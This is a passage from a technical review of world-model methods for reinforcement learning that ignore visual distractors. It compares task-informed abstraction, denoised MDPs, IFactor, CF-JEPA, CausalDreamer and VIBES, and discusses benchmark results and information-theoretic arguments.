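The researchers also tested TIA on Atari games, where they hadn't added the distractors themselves. They chose six games in which model-based agents had done badly, and used the same weights for all of them. In Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge, TIA improved substantially on DreamerV2 after 100 million steps, and matched or beat two strong model-free agents that had trained for twice as long. In Robotank, the task model's reconstruction emphasised the crosshair and the radar and left out background textures. However, unlike the robot experiments,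 the Atari comparison doesn't control for total model size. TIA's task model had 20 million parameters, as many as DreamerV2's whole world model, and its distractor model added another 12 million.

### Results from other groups

Later researchers found TIA less reliable. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, ran it three times per task with its default settings. On Cheetah Run with driving videos, it had the highest average score of the six agents they compared, 549, but the standard deviation was 239. On Hopper Stand with the same videos, it averaged only 201, close to DreamerV3's 174.

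On Hopper Stand with a plain background, TIA averaged 298 with a standard deviation of 512, while DreamerV3 averaged 867. Returns can't be negative, so TIA's figures are possible only if one of its three runs succeeded and the other two scored almost nothing. Adding a distractor model can therefore hurt performance when there is little to distract the agent.

Wang and colleagues, who developed denoised MDPs, traced some of this instability to the adversary. Some of their TIA runs collapsed partway through training, often just as the adversarial loss spiked and the distractor model stopped contributing to the reconstruction. A few runs collapsed without a spike, so the adversary may not be the only cause.

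Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *MInCo*. In their tests with video backgrounds, TIA and other methods that reconstruct images did worse than two methods without a decoder. They argue that reconstruction pushes information about the image into the latent state while the KL term pushes it out. As evidence, they measured the directions in which the two losses pushed the encoder on Walker Walk. For TIA, they conflicted more than half the time.

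Some conflict is expected, because any method that compresses images has to discard some detail. The conflict would explain poor performance only if the method discarded details the task needs. The paper's ablations also show that avoiding the conflict isn't enough, since the agent did worse without any visual training signal.

### What the reward check leaves open

Fu and colleagues also checked whether the adversary had done its job. They measured how well each model's latent state predicted the reward during training, using the loss

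−ln q(r) = 0.92 + (r − r̂)²/2,

where r̂ is the predicted reward. The lowest possible value is about 0.92. For comparison, they computed the loss of a constant guess, the running average of all past rewards. The task model's loss stayed just above 0.92, while the distractor model's loss followed that of the constant guess. They concluded that the features in the distractor model were independent of reward.

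This is good evidence that the distractor model doesn't improve its own reward predictor's output, but it doesn't quite show that the mutual information is zero. The distractor model was trained against this same predictor, so a new network trained from scratch on s⁻ might extract reward information that this one doesn't. The loss also depends only on the predicted average. A feature showing that the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, rather than exactly 0.5, would carry information about the reward without improving this score.

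More importantly, the check doesn't test whether background information has left the task model, only whether reward information has left the distractor model. Suppose s⁺ encodes both the cheetah and the traffic, while s⁻ encodes the traffic alone. The task model predicts the reward well and the distractor model can't, so the check gives the same result as it would for a perfect separation. If the video is fully predictable, this arrangement even satisfies all four assumptions about the state.

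The task model would encode traffic mainly to reconstruct the image, but in TIA the distractor model can reconstruct the traffic instead. The task model's limited size and KL term may then cause it to discard the traffic. However, no term in the objective specifically penalises background information in s⁺, and the KL penalty is small when the video moves smoothly.

We also can't tell from the reconstructions whether s⁺ contains information about the traffic. They show a robot with little or no background, but because of the mask, training doesn't reward the task decoder for drawing traffic, so the decoder can leave it out even if s⁺ contains that information.

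The missing test is to change only the background and see whether the task part changes. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on a related system. The system starts from a large pretrained world model and re-encodes each frame into four equal-sized groups of numbers, according to whether the content is controllable and whether it is relevant to reward. A reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input. When the researchers changed only the background, most of the resulting change in the numbers was outside those two groups.

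That is partial evidence in the direction that TIA's check doesn't cover. The reward-relevant groups make up half the representation, so half of even a randomly spread change would fall outside them. Some of the background change still reached these groups, where a trained probe might be able to detect it. The training objective also encourages these groups to predict reward without penalising them for carrying other information.

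### From white noise to video

If the task model always encodes only the robot, a new kind of background shouldn't matter. Fu and colleagues tested this by training agents on one kind of background and evaluating them on another, videos of people walking dogs.

Agents trained on driving videos kept their returns. On Cheetah Run, for example, TIA scored 557 on both kinds of video. But Dreamer's lower returns also held up, at 326 and 313, so this stability isn't specific to TIA. Agents trained on white noise did much worse on video:

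| Task | Dreamer, noise / video | TIA, noise / video |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 770 / 357 | 745 / 355 |
| Walker Run | 738 / 341 | 697 / 346 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 / 227 | 734 / 310 |

TIA lost about half or more of its return on every task and did about as well as Dreamer on two of the three. This happened because the distractor model doesn't remove the background from the image before the task model receives it. The task model's encoder has to ignore the background by itself, and it learns to do so only for backgrounds like those in training. For example, an encoder can cancel out white noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels, but averaging wouldn't remove the outline of a dog.

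Results in ManyWorld were similar. In tests with three distractors, TIA scored 233 after training with two and 186 after training with one. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent also needs a way to reject unfamiliar backgrounds while it acts.

### Distractors that don't fit the split

Other failures follow from TIA's assumptions about the state. In the noisy-sensor version of the Control Suite, a patch of the background video alters the reward. The distractor model can't encode that patch without helping the adversary, so the task model has to encode both the patch and the robot. Wang and colleagues found that TIA couldn't separate the noise in this setting.

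TIA also failed when the camera shook. A mask can combine a robot from one image with a background from another, but the shaking moves both at once. Each model would have to track the camera to draw its part of the image correctly, and two models that evolve separately can't share that information. In such cases, TIA either treated everything as relevant or produced a poor model, for example with the robot in the wrong pose. On RoboDesk, which combines several kinds of distractor, the distractor model captured nothing.

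*CF-JEPA* (2026), which splits its latent space in a similar way, notes that such a split works well for background pixels but can't handle objects that hide parts of the scene the task depends on, such as the robot.

TIA also struggles with distractors that resemble the robot. In *AD3*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) placed a second robot in the background that replayed recorded movements. TIA had beaten Dreamer on three of four tasks with driving videos in the background, but with the second robot it did worse than Dreamer on all four. On Walker Run, it scored 264 to Dreamer's 330. They point out that the second reconstruction assumes the task fills only a small part of the image. When the two robots are the same size, training the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image can lead it to represent the agent's robot in place of the task model.

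They found a second cause by varying the actions given to the distractor model in their own system, which has no adversary or second reconstruction. The two models swapped roles when the distractor model was given the agent's actions, as in TIA, but separated the robots cleanly when it was given the second robot's recorded actions. The agent's actions help predict only the agent's robot, so including them tends to make the distractor model encode that robot instead of the second one.

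Hutson and colleagues tested TIA with a background of coloured squares whose pattern is determined by the agent's last action and the time elapsed in the episode. TIA averaged 200 on Cheetah Run, with a standard deviation of 204, and about 1 on Hopper Stand. The other existing world models also did badly, probably mainly because the pattern is both intricate and perfectly predictable. TIA may also be handicapped because elapsed time can predict reward, as with the clock, in which case the adversary discourages the distractor model from encoding the pattern.

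The results on Reacher Easy show why independence from reward isn't enough. Fu and colleagues reported that TIA narrowed the gap in returns between plain and video backgrounds on this task, but Wang and colleagues found from the reconstructions that TIA failed to separate the arm from the video. The reward depends on the distance between the arm and a randomly placed target, so the arm's position alone barely predicts the reward. The distractor model can therefore encode the arm without helping the adversary predict the reward, even though the arm is the only thing in the image that the agent controls.

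## Controllability and denoised MDPs

The agent in Reacher Easy can move the arm but not the video, so its actions distinguish the two more clearly than reward does. Wang and colleagues use this difference in denoised MDPs, world models that sort information by controllability as well as by reward. They start by asking what information an agent can discard without losing any return.

### When information is safe to discard

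Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, that satisfy

p(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = p(x′ | x, a) p(y′ | y) and r = r_x(x′) + r_y(y′).

The first equation means that y evolves by itself, without influencing x. The second means that y can only add to the reward or subtract from it. The expected return is therefore the discounted sum of r_x plus the discounted sum of r_y. Actions don't affect the second sum, so the policy that maximises the first is optimal, and it needs only x.

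Wind breaks the first condition for a sailor because it moves the boat. A traffic light breaks the second because its effect on the reward depends on what the driver does. Suppose crossing is worth 1 on green and −10 on red, and waiting is always worth 0. If the light only added to the reward, it would change the value of crossing and waiting equally, so it couldn't make crossing better on green and waiting better on red. The light therefore has to go into x, even though the driver can't control it.

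The curtain example doesn't quite meet the second condition, because the light entering a room is closer to the product of the curtain's opening and the brightness outside than to their sum. The person can still ignore the weather because opening the curtain is best on any day, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But if the effort of opening the curtain reduced the reward by 0.3, and the light added 1 on a sunny day and 0.1 on a cloudy one, opening it would be best only on sunny days. The argument also covers only average return. An agent that had to keep its total reward above some threshold might need to know y.

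Reward-irrelevant information, such as the bird, must meet a different condition, which is that it affects only its own future. It can still react to everything else, including the agent's actions. The agent can discard it because it doesn't affect the reward.

### Two ways to divide the state

Wang and colleagues build two models from these conditions. The two-part model has only x and y. The three-part model adds z, which holds reward-irrelevant information and can depend on x, y and the action. In the two-part model, the bird has to go into x because it reacts to the curtain, while y can't react to anything. The table follows Wang and colleagues' own classification of what each kind of method keeps for the policy:

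| Method | Curtain | Bird | Weather | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (Dreamer) | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Bisimulation | keeps | drops | keeps | drops |
| Task-informed abstraction | keeps | depends on the image | keeps | depends on the image |
| Denoised MDP, two parts | keeps | keeps | drops | drops |
| Denoised MDP, three parts | keeps | drops | drops | drops |

These entries describe what each formulation allows, not measurements of trained encoders. "Weather" here means an uncontrollable factor that only adds to the reward.

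Even the three-part model can keep unnecessary information. Suppose wind pushes a boat and also turns a turbine whose output adds to the reward. Neither the wind nor the turbine can go into y, because the wind affects the boat and the turbine depends on the wind. All three end up in x, although the boat and the wind are enough for choosing actions. Wang and colleagues leave finer divisions that would solve this to future work.

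### Charging more for information in x

The equations don't force anything out of x. A model that puts the whole image into x and leaves the other parts empty satisfies them too. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the x that carries the least information about the observations, given the actions. They train an extended version of Dreamer's world model to minimise

L_recon + α (KL_x + β KL_y + β KL_z), with 0 < β ≤ 1.

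L_recon is the error in predicting the image and the reward. Each KL term is Dreamer's penalty on unpredictable information, applied to one part of the state. At β = 1, the penalty has the same weight for all three parts. At β = 0.125, the loss penalizes information in x eight times as heavily as information in y or z. The policy trains on x alone, using the model's estimate of r_x as its reward.

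The KL term acts as a price on information because of an identity. Leaving out earlier states and actions for simplicity, let q(x | o) be the encoder's output for image o, q̄(x) its average over all images, and p(x) the prediction made without the image. Then

average of KL(q(x | o) ‖ p(x)) = I(x; o) + KL(q̄(x) ‖ p(x)).

I(x; o) is the mutual information between x and the image. The last term is never negative, and it is zero when the prediction matches the average. So for a well-fitted model, the KL term equals the information x contains about the image.

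For example, if a lamp switches on or off at random, each new setting carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). With α = 1 and β = 0.125, the penalty for encoding the lamp is 0.69 per step in x and 0.09 in y. The image is equally easy to reconstruct either way, so the lamp goes into y. If the agent instead sets the lamp by trying random actions, the transition model for x receives the action and predicts the lamp perfectly, which reduces the penalty in x to 0. The model for y doesn't receive the action, so its penalty stays at 0.09 and the lamp moves to x.

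The extra weight can also push too much out of x. If the lamp responds correctly to the agent's actions only 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty adds a KL penalty of 0.33 with the lamp in x but still only 0.09 with it in y. The penalty is therefore lower in y, although the agent largely controls the lamp. At β = 1 it would be lower in x, at 0.33 against 0.69. Wang and colleagues' guarantee that x contains everything useful relies on the assumption that the model fits the true dynamics, but a strong enough penalty can give a worse-fitting model a lower total loss.

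In practice, the denoised MDP method softens the penalty by ignoring KL_x while it is below 3 nats, so it doesn't push x all the way to its minimum. This probably protects useful information, but 3 nats are also enough to distinguish about 20 equally likely backgrounds.

The denoised MDP avoids two sources of trouble in task-informed abstraction, the adversary and the mask. A single decoder reconstructs the image from all the parts together. If the camera shakes, y can track the shaking while x tracks the robot's pose, and the decoder can combine them. The model can also represent uncontrollable influences on the reward in y, which has its own reward term.

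### RoboDesk and the Control Suite

Wang and colleagues first tested the two-part model on RoboDesk, where a robot arm presses a button that turns a television picture green. To see what each part encoded, they varied one while holding the other constant and decoded the result. Varying x changed the arm, the button, its light and the green tint, while varying y changed the television programme, the camera and the room lighting. Dreamer captured all of these in its single latent state. In their illustrated example, the policy trained on the denoised model achieved a return of 628, compared with 519 for Dreamer and 436 for task-informed abstraction.

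The pictures are better evidence than those from task-informed abstraction, because no mask hides the background from the decoder. But if x held a second, fainter copy of the television programme, the decoder could ignore that copy and rely on y. Wang and colleagues didn't train a probe to look for one.

*Denoised MDPs: Learning World Models Better Than the World Itself* tests whether the encoder keeps information about the robot arm by fine-tuning each method's encoder to predict the arm's nine joint positions from an image. The denoised MDP's encoder gave the lowest error over a wide range of training-set sizes. In a separate comparison with encoders that receive three frames at once, PI-SAC had a lower error than the denoised MDP.

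The Control Suite results are returns averaged over Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy, with five runs. Dreamer, task-informed abstraction (TIA) and the denoised MDP had nearly equal numbers of parameters. CURL is a model-free agent that trains its encoder to give similar outputs for different random crops of the same image.

| Setting | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer | CURL | Deep bisimulation |
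|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 801 | 770 | 849 | 417 | 297 |
| Video | 598 | 407 | 228 | 478 | 188 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 261 | 212 | 354 | 80 |
| Video and shaking camera | 254 | 152 | 99 | 390 | 68 |

Dreamer did slightly better than the denoised MDP on plain backgrounds, but it lost almost three-quarters of its return when a video played, while the denoised MDP lost about a quarter. The noisy sensor, which lets the video alter the reward, barely reduced the denoised MDP's performance, even though the video's effect on the reward is only approximately additive.

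CURL did best when the camera shook. Wang and colleagues point out that its random cropping shifts the image much as a shaking camera does, which in effect builds in prior knowledge of the distractor. Still, this simple augmentation beat a model that had to learn about the shaking without that help. The denoised MDP also lost more than half its return when the shaking was added, so a clean separation in the decoded images didn't guarantee good control.

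The lead over other world models is less secure because of how β was tuned and how the policies were trained. Wang and colleagues set β to 1 on plain backgrounds, which switches off the extra penalty, and tuned it between 0.125 and 0.5 for tasks with distractors. They report that several values usually work well, but the choice still draws on knowledge of how noisy the environment is. The figures above come from policies trained on imagined sequences, as in Dreamer. When policies were instead trained with SAC on the learned latent states, the denoised MDP scored 310 with video backgrounds and task-informed abstraction scored 318. Sun and colleagues, who developed the hybrid world model with masked video, later described denoised MDPs as moderate performers with higher variance under distraction.

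### The blocks on the desk

The paper's summary describes useful information as both controllable and reward-relevant, but the two-part model used in the main experiments by construction keeps everything the agent can influence, including unrewarded side effects. On RoboDesk, this includes the blocks, the handle and the other movable objects on the desk. If the arm pushes a block, the uncontrollable part, y, can't predict the block's motion because its transition model receives neither the action nor the arm's position.

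Only the three-part model can represent such objects outside x. Wang and colleagues preferred the two-part model because the three-part model took longer to train (26 hours against 23 in one comparison) and sometimes performed worse. In their appendix's tests on Cheetah Run, with a plain background and with each kind of distractor, the two-part model often did slightly better. They suggest that the three-part model is harder to learn because its structure is more complex.

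Cheetah Run has no controllable distractors, so this comparison can't show whether z removes them. The paper classifies nothing as both controllable and reward-irrelevant in any of its Control Suite environments. RoboDesk does have such objects, but the paper doesn't compare the two models there or measure whether x encodes the blocks.

The descriptions of the RoboDesk pictures seem to suggest the opposite. The paper states that the model treats everything except the arm, button, light and green tint as noise, and Wang and colleagues' conference slides label the noise "All others". These descriptions don't fit a two-part model if the blocks move. A likely explanation is that the blocks hardly moved in the illustrated sequence, since the arm's task was to press a button. An object that stays still produces no change in either set of pictures.

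### Keeping only what actions affect

Inverse dynamics, the signal StarWM uses to predict the agent's actions, puts even more emphasis on control. It needs no reward, and a video that the agent's actions don't affect doesn't help predict them.

An inverse-dynamics loss also prevents collapse. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) combines this loss with self-prediction. In a test with a single moving dot, removing the loss made the encoder give essentially the same output for every position.

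Predicting an agent's last action can require very little information about its current state. Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B and steps left or right. The encoder can give the left sides of both rooms the same latent state, because the starting room and the side are enough to identify the action. Efroni and colleagues prove that one-step inverse dynamics can merge two states in this way whenever no single earlier state leads to both, even if the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state. An agent that explores with the merged representation may fail to find policies that reach every state. This is one reason their algorithm predicts a whole sequence of actions instead of only the latest one.

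A more serious objection is that an uncontrollable variable can determine the reward. In Reacher, for example, the target doesn't help to predict the action, but the agent must see it to know where to reach. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) acknowledges this limitation of its own method, action-bisimulation, which groups states by what actions can affect. The representation won't encode a goal that is part of the state but outside the agent's control. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning adjusts the encoder for each task. The paper also suggests adding a separate channel for task information, or learning a reward-based bisimulation on top.

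An encoder trained to predict actions and immediate rewards can still discard information the agent needs. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proves this with a small counterexample. The same reasoning applies when a sign shows which of two doors hides a prize. The agent doesn't control the sign and earns nothing for reading it, so an encoder can merge the sign's two versions and still predict every action and immediate reward. The agent then has to guess which door to open. Bisimulation would keep the two versions separate, because opening the same door leads to a different reward in each.

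Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), give an example in which controllability is a poor criterion for choosing state variables. A robot has to move a block to a goal, but only when the sun is out. An earlier method, causal dynamics learning, keeps every variable that actions can change, along with any that alter the effects of actions. It therefore keeps other movable blocks that are irrelevant to the task and drops the sun, which the robot needs. Their method instead keeps the variables that help predict the reward and every variable that influences those through the dynamics. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the resulting abstraction is a bisimulation. However, the method starts from a list of separate state variables, which an agent that receives only camera images doesn't have.

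*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) lets the designer choose whether to treat uncontrollable changes as noise. It uses inverse dynamics to train one branch of a world model on controllable changes, while a second branch models the rest without receiving actions. The designer can leave the second branch out of imagined sequences or let the reward predictor use both. Having two branches doesn't guarantee this separation, and in an earlier version of the system, the controllable branch sometimes learned both kinds of change.

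### Four groups instead of two or three

Liu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023) that a policy needs every reward-relevant variable, whether or not the agent controls it. Their system, IFactor, has a separate group of latent variables for each of the four kinds of information and gives the policy both reward-relevant groups. These two groups can influence each other, so the model can represent other drivers reacting when the agent's car cuts in.

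Liu and colleagues criticise denoised MDPs for relying on x alone, which they say is generally insufficient. The objection is fair against the slogan that only controllable, reward-relevant information matters, but weaker against the formal model, in which x can contain uncontrollable information. Drivers who react to the agent violate the conditions for y, as do traffic lights that change the value of crossing, so a correct fit puts both in x. Wang and colleagues report that x contained both the target and the arm on Reacher with video. In practice, however, the extra penalty on x could still push such variables out.

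IFactor also defines "controllable" more narrowly, as only what an action changes at the next step. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, it classifies the cart's position as controllable and the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because the push affects the pole a step later.

"Identifiable" refers to a theorem that, under certain assumptions, each learned group contains the same information as the corresponding true group, up to an invertible change of coordinates. The theorem requires that the image and future rewards together determine the true variables and any residual noise in the rewards, and that the true variables don't influence one another within a single time step. It applies to the ideal solution, not necessarily to the one training finds. On artificial data that met the assumptions, regressions between the learned and true groups explained about 98% of the variance, compared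 with about 34% to 37% for denoised MDPs. This difference is unsurprising because the data included dependencies that denoised MDPs don't allow.

A modified cart-and-pole task better shows what stays in the latent state. Liu and colleagues added a second cart and pole that moves by itself, and a green light that the agent can brighten or dim without affecting its reward. They then tried to predict each true variable from the learned groups. In this small test, the two reward-relevant groups together contained no detectable information about the uncontrollable cart and pole. But they explained 18% of the variance in the controllable light's brightness, compared with 79% for the group meant to hold it.

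On RoboDesk, IFactor's returns were comparable to those of the denoised MDP. Liu and colleagues also trained new policies on different combinations of IFactor's groups of latent variables. Policies did best with only the two reward-relevant groups, and worse without the uncontrollable one or with reward-irrelevant information added. The screen's green tint ended up in a reward-irrelevant group, although it enters the reward formula directly. Liu and colleagues explain that the tint adds no information about the reward if the latent state already captures whether the arm is pressing the button. An encoder trained on reward can thus drop a rewarded quantity if something else in the latent state predicts it.

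In the Control Suite tests, IFactor had the highest average return in most settings. With video and a shaking camera, the results were:

| Task | IFactor | Denoised MDP | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 418 | 294 | 169 |
| Walker Walk | 524 | 291 | 448 |
| Reacher Easy | 736 | 213 | 632 |

CURL's advantage over the denoised MDP came from Walker and Reacher. IFactor's policy received twice as many latent dimensions as the denoised MDP's x has, so dividing the latents into four groups may not explain all of the improvement. On Reacher, IFactor also needed extra training terms that make the controllable groups informative about the action and the other groups uninformative. Without these terms, the groups became entangled and returns fell.

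### CF-JEPA

*CF-JEPA*, published in October 2026 by Morgan Byrd, Robert Wright and Sehoon Ha, splits the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts without using a decoder or rewards. Its encoder outputs 192 numbers, 128 for the controllable part and 64 for the uncontrollable part. Each part is used to predict its own next value, but only the controllable part's predictor receives the action. Inverse dynamics trains the encoder to keep information about the action in the controllable part, and an adversary trains it to remove that information from the uncontrollable part. A penalty called SIGReg spreads out the latent states to prevent collapse. To act, the system searches for actions that bring the controllable part close to its value for a goal image.

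Byrd and colleagues compared it with LeWM, which uses self-prediction and SIGReg without a split, and with the sensorimotor world model. The distractors were two coloured rectangles sliding along the edges of the image without covering the task. The success rates, without and with the rectangles, were:

| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% / 7% | 66% / 10% | 61% / 48% |
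| PushT | 96% / 1% | 83% / 86% | 78% / 87% |
| OGBench Cube | 74% / 42% | 84% / 84% | 81% / 85% |
| TwoRoom | 87% / 33% | 99% / 98% | 95% / 95% |

Inverse dynamics alone was enough on three of the four tasks, and the split made a large difference only on Reacher, where the arm is thin. The split's advantage grew with clutter. With 64 rectangles on PushT, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and the sensorimotor model 27%. The cube task is a weak test because the robot's controller doesn't require a view of the arm. Success there stayed the same even when the camera was moved so that the robot was out of view.

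Byrd and colleagues suggest an explanation for the improvement on PushT, from 78% to 87%. The agent pushes a block, and without rectangles the scene contains nothing uncontrollable. SIGReg may still force the uncontrollable part of the representation to carry information, so that part encodes information about the task. In support, probes recovered the block's position and angle better from the controllable part when training included rectangles, with the share of variance explained rising by 10 and 7 percentage points. The part labeled "uncontrollable" may therefore also contain information about things the agent can move.

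No term specifically removes the rectangles from the controllable part either. The adversary acts only on the other part, which leaves the same gap as in task-informed abstraction. Byrd and colleagues trained a decoder on Reacher and found that the controllable part preserved the arm, while the latent states of both rival models had lost it. But they show these reconstructions only for images without rectangles, so we can't tell from them whether information about the rectangles remained.

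The problem of the uncontrollable goal doesn't arise in these tests, because each goal is an image of a state that the agent can bring about. It would arise in a task with a separate target or a traffic light. CF-JEPA also assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues note that this assumption would fail for a robot working beside a person.

### CausalDreamer

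CausalDreamer, also from October 2026, uses the same four categories as IFactor but adds them to a large pretrained world model. Jha and colleagues scored it on a scale where random actions earn 0 and an expert earns 1. On ten familiar tasks, it averaged 0.199, compared with 0.175 for the original model. Further training without the four categories gave 0.167, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain. On six altered versions of these tasks, the averages were 0.307 and 0.246.

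Scores improved most clearly on the two tasks with a changed background, from 0.088 to 0.175 and from 0.087 to 0.316, and on the one task with a changed object, from 0.005 to 0.222. CausalDreamer did worse on all three tasks with a changed maze, and neither model did meaningfully better than random in new environments. Each task's average covers only 20 episodes, one per starting condition, without significance tests.

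When only the background changed, the two reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79% of the change in the latent state on one task and 74% on the other. In the original representation, the corresponding halves accounted for 44% and 46%.

The division by controllability has less support. Only the controllable groups receive the action as an input, but no loss requires them to represent its effects, and Jha and colleagues didn't test whether they do. A group could in principle store only the action and nothing about its effects. CausalDreamer also keeps the reward-irrelevant groups when it plans. Its dynamics model predicts all four groups, and the network that scores each plan can use all of them.

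## Why an encoder discards what it does not need

Reward prediction penalises an encoder for losing features that affect reward, but not for keeping other features. If the background disappears from the latent state, some other part of training must have removed it. Likely causes include limited capacity, data augmentation, attention masks and pretrained visual features.

### Two numbers and a zero weight

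Suppose the latent state has two numbers, p for the robot's position and b for the background. A reward predictor outputs

r̂ = w_p p + w_b b,

and training minimises (r − r̂)². If the reward equals the position, the best weights are w_p = 1 and w_b = 0. The loss is then (r − p)², which doesn't contain b. An encoder that always sets b to 0 and an encoder that uses b to identify every video frame therefore have exactly the same loss. Both are sufficient for predicting reward, but only the first is minimal. The gradient with respect to b is −2(r − r̂)w_b, which is 0, so training on reward no longer changes how the encoder computes b.

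Until w_b reaches 0, the loss still affects b. Let b = vx, where x describes the background and v is a weight in the encoder. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, is unrelated to the reward, and the position part is already correct, the average loss is w_b²v². Training can lower it by shrinking either weight. Gradient descent with small steps shrinks both while keeping v² − w_b² constant, so in this example the initial weights determine whether the encoder drops the background. If v starts at 1 and w_b at 0.5, training ends with w_b = 0 and v ≈ 0.87, and the encoder keeps most of the background signal. If the starting values are swapped, v falls to 0 and the encoder drops the signal.

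### Weight decay

Weight decay is a small penalty on the square of every weight, which shrinks all the weights a little at each update. The reward loss pushes the useful weights back up, but nothing does the same for v, so it shrinks towards 0.

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found this effect in networks trained to predict a few numbers, such as an expert's actions from a robot's state. They used six datasets, including Swimmer, Reacher, Hopper and images from the CARLA driving simulator. With weight decay, almost all the variation in the last hidden layer's features lay in only as many directions as there were numbers to predict. This collapse did not occur without weight decay, but a very small amount was enough to cause it.

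A simplified model explains the result by treating the features H as free variables and the output weights W as the only layer. Infinitely many solutions fit the targets equally well, including some with extra features, but adding penalties on H and W confines the features of the best solutions to the directions needed for the targets. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) cautions that this model leaves out much of how real networks behave.

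This kind of collapse removes more than distractors. A network that predicts only the current reward has one target, so full collapse would leave a single direction in the representation and discard the angle of the cheetah's knee along with the traffic. An agent also has to predict values or future latent states, so its encoder has to preserve more information.

The collapse may also happen in the layers after the latent state. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, measured every layer of eight-layer networks trained on Swimmer and Hopper. Several layers near the output collapsed, but earlier ones did not. A reward predictor with several layers could therefore filter out the background in its own layers, so the latent state would still contain it. Rangamani and Unal also found that the collapse requires weight decay.

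If the latent state contains no noise, b keeps its information about the background even when v is tiny, because another network can scale b back up. But if the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, b can carry at most about 6.6 bits (one bit distinguishes two equally likely cases) about the background when v = 1, and less than 0.01 bits when v = 0.001.

### How much room is left for the background

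Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, derive a general limit. They call a variable n a nuisance if it affects the observation x but is statistically independent of the target y. For any sufficient representation z,

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y),

where I is mutual information. The representation can hold no more information about the nuisance than the amount left over after it has stored what the target requires.

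Suppose an image shows a robot in one of four positions, each with a different reward, in front of one of eight backgrounds, and all combinations are equally likely. The position takes 2 bits to encode and the background takes 3. A latent state that carries all 5 bits can identify the background, and one limited to 3 bits can still hold 1 bit about it. A sufficient encoder has to drop the background completely only if the limit is 2 bits. Achille and Soatto prove that, apart from a usually small error term, a sufficient representation is as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

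Their definition of a nuisance fits a random video better than it fits objects that a walking robot knocks over. A faster robot may knock over more of them, so the fallen objects can be correlated with reward even though they don't affect it.

The information bottleneck is one way to approach a minimal representation. It minimises H(y | z) + βI(z; x), where the first term is the remaining uncertainty about the target y given the representation z, and the second penalises all information z contains about the observation x. Achille and Soatto show that this yields a sufficient and invariant representation as β approaches 0. In practice, β has to be large enough to have an effect. *TransMASK* (2026), a paper on robots that imitate an expert, notes that too small a penalty leaves nuisances in the latent state, while too large a penalty removes information needed to predict the expert's action.

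Dreamer's KL term is more selective and does little to remove a smoothly moving video. Denoised MDPs weight this term differently for different parts of the state. Other agents limit information directly. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RepDIB, which uses discrete latent states, and DRIBO, which keeps the information that different views of a scene share.

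Reducing the number of dimensions only weakly limits the information an encoder can keep, because a single noise-free number can encode both a position and a video frame in its digits. In theory, ordinary supervised training may also favour minimal representations, but *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) notes that large networks trained without regularisation may not reach them.

### VIBES

VIBES, a November 2026 method from Freed and colleagues, combines reward prediction with a noisy bottleneck and replaces Dreamer's way of learning a world model. It has no decoder. Its encoder receives the whole history of images and actions, outputs 50 numbers whose squares add up to 1, and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each.

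At each time step, the world model maximises

log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | all earlier images, actions and latent states) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

The first term measures how well the dynamics model predicts the latent state from the previous latent state and action. The second compares this prediction with that of the adversary q, a separate network that predicts the same latent state from the whole history. If the adversary predicts better, the previous latent state has lost useful information. The last term favors accurate reward predictions.

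For example, suppose a light flashes red or green, and the reward one step later depends on its colour. To predict the reward, the encoder must store the colour in the second latent state. If the first latent state lacks the colour, the dynamics model cannot predict the colour in the second, but the adversary can because it has access to the image of the flash. The difference is one bit, and the encoder can eliminate it by storing the colour in the first latent state. The objective therefore preserves information that affects reward only later.

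Freed and colleagues prove that, with a perfect adversary, the expected value of the objective is

L = C − Δ − M.

C depends only on the environment and the data. M is the error of the dynamics and reward models compared with the best possible predictions from the latent state. Δ measures violations of sufficiency:

Δ = Σₜ [ I(sₜ; earlier history | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + I(rₜ; history | sₜ, aₜ) ].

The first part is how much the history adds to predictions of the next latent state, and the second is how much it adds to predictions of reward. In the example with the light, an encoder that discarded the flash would have a Δ of one bit. If the models are flexible enough, maximising L is the same as minimising Δ.

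In a second theorem, Freed and colleagues show that if an encoder can make Δ exactly 0, every optimal encoder groups histories into a bisimulation, though not necessarily the coarsest one. They write that "neither result implies that distractors are discarded", because an encoder that preserves the full history is also sufficient. They attribute the pressure to discard distractors to the bottleneck, which their theory doesn't cover.

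The bottleneck's noise also prevents exact sufficiency. Gaussian noise can turn any latent state into any other, however rarely, so no latent state identifies its history with certainty. The implemented encoder can therefore only approximate the ideal described by the second theorem.

### How tight the bottleneck is

The standard formula for a noisy channel gives an upper limit on what the VIBES latent state can carry. The squares add up to 1, so the average square is 0.02, compared with a noise variance of 0.0001. The limit is

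50 × ½ log₂(1 + 0.02/0.0001) ≈ 191 bits per step.

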